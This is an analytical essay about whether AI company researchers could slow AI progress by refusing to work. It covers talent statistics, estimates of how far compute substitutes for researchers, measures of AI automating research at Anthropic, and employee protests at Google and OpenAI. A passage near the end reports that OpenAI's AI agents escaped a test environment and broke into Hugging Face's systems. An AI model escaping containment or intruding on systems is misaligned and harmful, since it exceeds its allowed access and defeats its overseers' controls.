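The United States has about 42 percent of the authors and inventors in the 21 countries that Stanford HAI lists. India and Germany follow with about 50,000 and 49,000, then Britain with 34,000 and Canada with 31,000. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population, with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each. These shares are a poor guide to the world as a whole because the list omits China. Stanford HAI credits China with 30 of 2025's notable models, compared with 50 for the United States and 5 for South Korea.

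*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, is the standard source for comparisons that include China. It covers researchers with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Of these researchers, 47 percent earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. The gap in place of work was far wider in 2019, when the United States had 59 percent and China 11 percent. These figures are out of date and have the weakness of all conference data, but they show that the country that educates a researcher is often not the one that benefits from the research.

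The American share can fall without researchers leaving. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. China's share probably grew mainly because more of its graduates stayed in China or began to publish at the top conferences. If so, an American policy aimed at keeping foreign researchers would address the smaller part of the change.

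DeepSeek is the clearest case of a strong company with mostly domestic talent. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traces the careers of the researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. American rules on study and employment could therefore have affected some of DeepSeek's staff, but would have missed most of them. The study counts each researcher equally, so it doesn't show whether those with American experience contributed more than their share.

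Movement between countries has slowed. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with most of the latest drop coming in a single year. The country still gains more people than it loses, but its net inflow on Zeki's measure, a twelve-month average, fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Canada and Germany lost more people than they attracted.

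Frontier work does not appear to require a doctorate. In the same data, only 42 percent of the American authors and inventors have one, and in India the figure is 19 percent. A rule that counted only people with doctorates as researchers would miss a large part of the workforce.

### How companies fared after losing senior people

The best-known departure of senior researchers did little visible harm to their old employer, which is evidence against the idea that a few such people are irreplaceable. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, as Palazzolo notes. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and it produced more notable models that year than any other organization. The people who left built a rival, so there were two frontier companies where there had been one. This should discourage anyone who hopes that departures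 will slow AI.

All eight inventors of the Transformer had left Google by 2023, yet the company still ranked second for notable models in 2025. One of them, Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, later returned, and then left again for OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Information. Fortune (2025) names another, Niki Parmar, among the former Google researchers who joined Anthropic. The departures may have delayed Google, since OpenAI turned the Transformer into the first hugely popular chatbot, but Google's own caution about releasing products could explain that equally well. It is too soon for outsiders to judge the effect of Shazeer's latest departure.

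I would not be right to read these cases as proof that anyone can be replaced.

Both companies were growing fast and could afford to hire. OpenAI, for example, doubled its staff during 2023. Nobody can know what models they would have built if the people who left had stayed. The cases also come from companies that survived, and a small laboratory that collapsed after losing its best people would attract less attention.

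The evidence that individual researchers are replaceable comes from cases in which people left one company at a time. A company that loses 20 leading researchers can recruit from its rivals. If every frontier company lost 20 in the same month, none could fill the gap that way, and all of them would have to promote or train people. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to the effects of an industry-wide refusal.

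Recent changes in hiring could make senior people harder to replace. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, as AI agents take on more work. Hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. If people acquire that judgment mainly by starting in junior jobs, companies that hire fewer juniors will eventually have fewer candidates to replace their leaders. For now they can recruit experienced people from elsewhere, and AI systems may take over some senior work before any shortage appears.

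### Data that would settle the size of the core

The most useful evidence would be a record of who made the main technical decisions on several successive models at each company. If the same 30 people led every model, the core group would be small and probably hard to replace. If the leads changed each time and progress did not slow, that would show that many people can do the job. Companies could give these records to a regulator in confidence.

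A second measure is how long new recruits take to lead a major experiment without close supervision. Companies could compare this time for recruits from universities, rival companies and unrelated fields, which would show how large the pool of possible replacements is.

Delays after unplanned absences would indicate how much work depends on one researcher more reliably than delays after resignations. Researchers often resign when a project is already going badly, or after preparing a colleague to take over, whereas illness or a sudden visa problem gives the team no time to prepare. A company could estimate this dependence by comparing its schedules before and after such absences.

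Outsiders have much less information. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily computing power can replace researchers, but its best wage data came from DeepMind alone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could be used to calculate how long research vacancies stay open. A vacancy that stays open for months may mean a skill is scarce, but companies also leave a single advertisement up while they hire many people through it.

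## How much AI progress still depends on human researchers

A frontier AI company that cannot replace the researchers it loses still has its chips, software and AI systems. How much its research slows depends on how well these make up for the missing people. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of each input.

### How much slower research would go

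A common version for research has two inputs:

R = [aL<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)K<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

R is research output, L is the number of researchers, and K is research compute, the computing power a company uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of researchers relative to compute, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so plentiful compute makes up for much of a shortage of researchers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

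Suppose that both inputs carry equal weight (a = 0.5) and both start at 1, so that output also starts at 1. Half the researchers then leave and the chips stay. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output becomes

[0.5 × √0.5 + 0.5 × 1]<sup>2</sup> = 0.73,

which is a fall of 27 percent. Other cases work the same way, except that at an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula turns into L<sup>a</sup>K<sup>1−a</sup>.

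| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output if half leave | If 90 percent leave | If all leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 57% | 75% |
| 1 | 29% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |

Losing half the researchers reduces output by much less than half, because those who remain have twice as many chips each. The loss is about the same in all three rows, and the elasticity makes a large difference only when nearly everyone leaves. Under these assumptions, a month-long strike by half the researchers would delay progress by about nine days if work then resumed at its old pace.

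When the elasticity of substitution is near zero, the loss from researchers leaving depends on whether researchers or computing power is scarce. Output then equals the smaller of L and K, as if every experiment needed a fixed number of researchers. If half its researchers leave, a company that had just enough to use its chips loses half its output, while a company that had twice as many as it needed loses none. Researchers who are usually waiting for computing power may therefore have little leverage, however skilled they are.

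The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that standard models of research imply enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A company that lost the best half of its researchers would probably slow down more than the table suggests. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so progress may fall by less than research output does. If doubling research output speeds up progress by only 41 percent, a 29 percent fall in output slows progress by 16 percent.

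### Estimates from company data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made a first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, research compute and chip rental prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should buy more compute per researcher, and the increase should be larger if compute is a better substitute for researchers. At an elasticity of 2, for example, a 10 percent rise in relative wages should raise compute per researcher by about 20 percent.

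The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58 when compute is measured as a raw number of calculations, which makes compute a strong substitute for researchers. At that elasticity, if researchers and compute have equal weights, losing half the researchers would cut output by 27 percent, and losing 90 percent would cut it by 54 percent.

Another estimate used the number of experiments, instead of calculations, as the second input. Some ideas need a test near the scale of the best current models, and those models keep growing. If a company's compute and the size of its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An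 elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so losing half the researchers could reduce output by anything up to half.

Both results reflect the shrinking share of research spending that went to wages. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, so companies were spending more on compute as it became cheaper, as one would expect if it could replace people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in experiments, compute became more expensive, yet companies still spent more on it, which suggests that they could not do without it.

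Which estimate to believe depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. The K2 team settled the main choices for its largest model with small experiments, so companies don't need to test everything at full scale. This somewhat favors the higher estimate, though an idea that works in a small model can still fail in a large one.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. They describe the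 results as similar under every check they tried, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the higher estimate to 0.89, which implies that compute and labor are complements.

The weight on researchers matters as much as the elasticity. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assumed an elasticity of 1 and gave labor an exponent of 0.8 and compute 0.2. Losing half the researchers would then cut output by 43 percent, and losing 90 percent would cut it by 84 percent. They argued that AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two, because research also needs people, whose numbers grow slowly.

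The labor exponent of 0.8 is the share of value added that US research and development organizations spend on staff, and it was not fitted to AI data. The resulting model fits the long history of papers and patents well, but recent scores on AI benchmarks have grown much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. A frontier AI company also spends far more on chips than an ordinary research organization. If staff made up only 30 percent of its research costs, the same method would give a labor exponent of 0.3, and losing half the researchers would reduce research output by 19 percent.

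In 2023, CSET drew on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers to argue that talent was likely a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. That finding is now out of date because it came before companies had AI agents that could do research tasks. It also described the whole field, including academics who never train large models.

### What changes when AI does part of the work

The estimates above count only people as labor. Whitfill and Wu also consider the case where an AI system can do a researcher's job. Total research labor is then the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers the company has the chips to run.

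If AI supplies half of all research labor and half the human researchers leave, research labor (L) falls from 1 to 0.75. Output then falls by 13 or 14 percent at the elasticities in the table, compared with about 30 percent when people do all the research. If AI supplies nine tenths of the labor, losing half the humans removes only 5 percent of it, and output falls by less than 3 percent. The employer could also replace the lost labor by running more AI researchers. If AI had been supplying half the labor, the employer would need 50 percent more of them, and could run them on chips that now serve customers.

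This arithmetic holds only if AI can do what the missing people did. AI could instead be a tool that multiplies what each person does. Suppose every researcher gets four times as much done by directing a group of agents. Unless the remaining researchers can take over the idle agents, losing half the researchers would still remove half the labor, and each departure would remove four times as much work as before. The effect of automation on researchers' bargaining power therefore depends on whether AI adds to human labor or multiplies it.

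Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Anthropic's engineering figures, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, show that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't the same as more progress.

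Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader index covering both research and engineering. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into 378 narrow categories and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each one. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time, or nearly six for every employee Anthropic had at the end of September.

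The index can't support the conclusion that losing half the human researchers would remove 37 percent of research labor. That figure assumes that Claude supplies 26 percent of the labor, but Claude rated its own contribution, and people still do part of the work it leads. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic weights each category by the staff time it takes, so a task that AI has made quick for people may count for little. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raises a more basic problem. A company that has AI takes on work it would not otherwise have done, so the share of work done by AI doesn't show how much of the original work still needs people.

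### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

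Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, so without it the pace would fall to 1.2, a drop of 40 percent. Anthropic therefore already depends considerably on AI. But this figure doesn't measure how much the company would lose if people left. A doubled pace could mean that agents do work on their own that people used to do, or that each person achieves more with agents' help. In the second case, a researcher's departure now slows progress more than it would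 have two years ago.

Most of the evidence that might distinguish between these possibilities is not public. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

An earlier dispute was about how much faster progress becomes when labor speeds up. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through better staff productivity would take about ten times the gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean roughly a fortyfold speed-up, and guessed that a fivefold one would be enough. In the equal-weight formula, doubling output takes five times the labor at an elasticity of about 0.75 and forty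 times at about 0.5. These elasticities match the two estimates only roughly, because making researchers faster is worth more than adding researchers who duplicate each other's work.

The two positions lead to very different forecasts of an intelligence explosion but nearly the same estimate of how much researchers could slow progress by refusing to work. With those elasticities, losing half the researchers slows progress by 31 or 33 percent, provided that people still do all the research.

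### Whether the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks

People who think researchers will keep their leverage can reply that the last tasks left to humans may hold up all the others. Someone has to choose which directions to pursue, approve expensive training runs and judge whether a result is real. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can become. If the human part takes 10 percent of the original time and can't go faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

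The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. In one of the future scenarios Anthropic has described, according to the news site The Decoder, people keep setting the direction and review remains the bottleneck.

Tadepalli builds the same idea into a model of AI research. AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity σ of 0.61 in the main calculation. However much AI labor the company has, its research output cannot exceed

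L(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>.

If AI can do half the tasks, this ceiling is about six times what the people could produce alone, and if it can do nine tenths, about 370 times. The ceiling is always proportional to L, so once AI labor is abundant, losing half the people cuts output by close to half, even if they do only a small part of the work.

The effect of losing researchers depends heavily on α. Suppose AI supplies nine tenths of research labor and half the people leave. By Tadepalli's formula, research output falls by 44 percent if AI can do only half the tasks, by 8 percent if it can do nine tenths of them, and by 5 percent if it can do nearly all. The few people left in a heavily automated company would therefore keep their leverage only while a wide range of tasks still requires people.

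The range of work that only people can do may be shrinking fast. Tadepalli estimates the change using METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. By this estimate, each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60 percent of the work that until then only people could do. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the human-only share would fall by more than 90 percent in a year.

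This assumes that longer tasks are harder, and that a model can do everything below a certain length. Approving a training run may take a senior researcher ten minutes, while a bad decision could waste weeks of computing power. If tasks were automated in order of length, this approval would be among the first. The data also come from 96 software and research tasks, which may be weak evidence of how well models can exercise a research leader's judgment.

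Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. This requires AI to take on new tasks quickly and to use computing power more efficiently on tasks it can already do. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Researchers' leverage depends more on which of the two improves too slowly. If AI is slow to take on new tasks, output stays proportional to the number of people. If it is slow to become more efficient, AI labor becomes the limit and the number of people eventually stops mattering. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations, which counts against lasting leverage. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and assumes that AI never takes over research completely.

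Direct evidence on judgment is mixed. According to The Next Web, when Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with the human's, Claude's came out ahead in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a much narrower task than deciding which projects to fund, but it is the kind of work that humans were expected to keep doing. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and that none met its standard for employees.

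Anthropic's code figures are also hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the bottleneck argument, in which no amount of code can substitute for researchers' other work. In a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of METR, a commenter calculates that if this other work used to take half of researchers' time, useful code output could at most double. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per engineer. Either the bottleneck is less strict than the calculation assumes, or much of the extra code adds little, for example because researchers test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

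Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's index in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a few months of rapid growth, but the tasks AI has not yet taken over may be the hardest.

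Some bottlenecks exist because the company chose them. A company may, for safety reasons, require a person to approve each training run, even if an AI system could make the decision about as well. If the approvers went on strike, the company could drop the requirement. They would have lasting leverage only if AI were clearly worse at judging runs, or if a law or contract required a human decision.

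### Measurements that would show refusal losing its force

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Controlled trials have problems too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes results biased by developers who declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

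A more direct test would vary the number of people. A company could give similar projects the same computing power and access to AI, randomly assign full teams to some and half-size teams to others, and compare how long each takes to reach a preset result. If halving a team slowed work by 30 percent one year and 5 percent the next, researchers would have lost most of their power to slow progress by refusing to work. The company would also need to test separately what happens when senior people leave, since projects might continue without junior staff but stall without a leader.

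Companies could also record how often people overrule AI. If researchers reject a third of the experiments that AI proposes, and the rejected ones do badly when someone runs a sample of them anyway, human judgment is still contributing a lot. If researchers approve 99 in 100, or their rejections are no better than chance, the company could manage without the researchers. A related measure is how much AI agents accomplish over a holiday, counting only results that staff later keep.

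Anthropic releases only totals of its ratings, which could rise from 26 to 60 percent while people still did the tasks that delay all the others. Publishing the ratings for each kind of task would help outsiders see what is left for people to do, and whether AI has begun to lead direction-setting and final approval.

The pace of progress should also be measured in a way that doesn't depend on staff opinion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. If loss kept falling at the same rate after a company had cut its research staff or lost many of them to resignations, progress would depend less on human researchers than before. Kaplan warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, so a company's progress there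 could slow down or speed up without affecting the loss.

Outsiders would need access to collect most of this information. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Companies have reasons to want a second opinion on record. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

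## What happens when AI company employees refuse

Most refusals by employees of AI companies have been over military contracts, but in 2026 many employees also objected to the speed of development. A protest can change a company's policy, such as which customers it accepts or which laws it supports, but slowing the research that makes models more capable is harder.

### Military contracts at Google

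In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, as part of Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in spring 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract expire in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it gave up its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the principles but also its lack of some government certifications.

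The Google employees got most of what they wanted, and few suffered for it. But Google finished the contract, and the military found another supplier. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after adopting them.

Later protests were less successful. In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to demand an end to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, by the organizers' count, and kept the contract.

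Another campaign began in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google was negotiating its own classified contract. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organized a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that would allow the same uses. About 250 employees signed it within a day or two. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In late April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work altogether.

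Google signed the contract anyway. According to press reports, it lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It advises against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Turner resigned without another job, and knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

Turner had thought that Google would care about losing a few stars, but not about 100 engineers quitting. The plan therefore depended on Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, referred it to senior policy staff, but Turner says they never gave an assessment.

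New York Times reporting confirms the outline of this story. The newspaper covered the petition, and in March it reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. A former official told the newspaper that the court brief had added to their concerns. Turner had recruited Dean and nearly half of the 18 Google DeepMind employees who signed the brief, so his campaign probably contributed to the hesitation, which was brief and came from the Pentagon rather than Google.

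Other parts of the account are harder to check. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean could have made the threat in private and failed to get stronger terms.

Several things had changed since 2018. Fewer employees signed, although Google had grown, and the company no longer had a written ban on weapons work. Refusing had become more dangerous, because the government had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could drive away many of a company's other customers. The Pentagon was also making agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so it had alternatives to Google.

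### The threat to leave OpenAI

The most successful threat by AI company employees was meant to reinstate a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Three of the four remaining directors left the board, and none of the signers had to carry out the threat.

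More than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff agreed on a demand over a single weekend, which shows that AI researchers can act together. But the circumstances made it unusually easy. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to everyone who left. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Senior managers supported the demand, and a handful of directors could grant it immediately.

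Researchers who wanted to stop a training run would have none of these advantages. Stopping it would probably lower the value of their shares, their managers would oppose them, and a rival would hire them only to do the same work. Even if the staff had carried out their 2023 threat, they would mainly have moved the research to Microsoft.

### Warnings about the pace of development

Employees of several rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. A copy of the signatory list from July 28 has 1,134 entries, of which 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 are from elsewhere, so few employees of Chinese companies, if any, had signed. By September the list had passed 1,300 signatories.

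The signers include recruiters and sales staff as well as frontier researchers, though at least five signers from OpenAI said they work on pretraining. Senior industry leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

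The statement asked no company to slow down at the time and committed nobody to stop working, so it was not a refusal, and hardly a protest against management. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause, only the option of one later. Signers risked little, and the main result was to make a slowdown respectable to discuss within the industry.

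One of the signers, Jacob Coxon, went much further and resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He publicly warned that both companies were racing toward AI that improves itself, and said he was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also gave up his Anthropic shares, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The shares were two months from vesting, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

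Coxon asked other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of quietly continuing their work. Two senior colleagues publicly supported him but did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

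The resignation's main effect was political. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (News International, 2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The New York City Council, which was considering its own AI safeguards, invited him to testify in October, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a hoax.

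### Policy changes and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers had been criticizing their company's politics for some time. That autumn its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had openly attacked. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits, as Curi reports.

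On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had all recently posted about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

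All three fired employees dispute OpenAI's explanation, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious security incident, and says the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR. Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property and says OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety organizations. Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

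OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Whoever is right, an employee who wants to raise a concern now has to consider whether ordinary contact with an outside evaluator could later count as a breach. The three researchers warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that their dismissal was already discouraging former colleagues.

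### Other explanations for the policy changes

Executives may have changed course for reasons that had little to do with their staff, such as faster technical progress or the political backlash against AI.

Brockman's canceled donation is the best evidence for staff influence. Researchers had criticized that group, and faster progress in AI doesn't explain why he would stop funding it. Criticism from outside the company might explain it, however, because large political donations attract that too. The late support for the California bill is weaker evidence. A company that expects a bill to pass has reason to endorse it and try to influence the details, whatever its employees think. Curi's sources describe companies doing this.

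The cases at Google and OpenAI also differ in how much outside support the employees had. In 2023, OpenAI's employees won with the backing of the company's largest investor. In autumn 2026, much of the public and many state lawmakers wanted the same thing as OpenAI's researchers. Google's employees faced government opposition in spring 2026 and lost. The Maven protest is the clearest case of employees winning largely by themselves, and the contract Google gave up was small compared with its revenue.

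Google also turned down some military work without a public protest. In February 2026, before Turner's petition, it left a $100 million Pentagon competition for controlling drone swarms. Bloomberg reported that an internal ethics review led to the withdrawal, while Google officially cited a lack of resources. Management can evidently refuse a weapons project for its own reasons, so a withdrawal after a petition doesn't prove that the petition caused it.

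Both explanations can be true. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If executives believe this, employees influence policy without refusing anything, and counting strikes and resignations would understate their power. Internal messages from the weeks before each decision would be the best evidence of whether executives believe it, but none are public.

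### Whether a refusal has stopped a training run

There is no public record of an employee refusal stopping a training run. The closest case came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, partly in response to the July statement.

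The employees deserve some credit for the pause, but less than it may seem, because the breach came first and is enough to explain it. It is also unclear what the companies paused. According to Huamani, they announced a pause in "some evaluations", which would have stopped certain tests while training continued. On August 28, a month after the employees' statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

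AI companies also cancel or delay models for other reasons. OpenAI canceled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, which kept it from customers but did not halt research. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. This did slow training, but Anthropic presented the delay as its own decision, and no report connects it with a refusal.

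*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several said executives were out of touch with the danger.

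Mills doesn't say how many people wanted to stop training, or whether anyone had refused to work on it. Much of the debate was about keeping future models for internal use, which would do little to slow research and might help a company concentrate on automating that research. Wright (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that both companies kept training more powerful systems, although neither needed the government's permission to slow down.

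A single resignation usually has almost no direct effect on the pace of research. In the model that gives people and computing power equal weight, a company that loses one of its 500 researchers loses about 0.1 percent of its research output, though losing an exceptional researcher would reduce output more. Coxon's warning almost certainly had more influence than the loss of his work.

Some refusals may never become public. A researcher can ask to move to another project, and a manager who wants to avoid an argument can agree and give the work to someone else. If this happens often, companies already spend time reassigning employees who have doubts, but the training runs still go ahead.

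### Why acting together is hard

People who share a concern don't always act on it together. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why with a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join.

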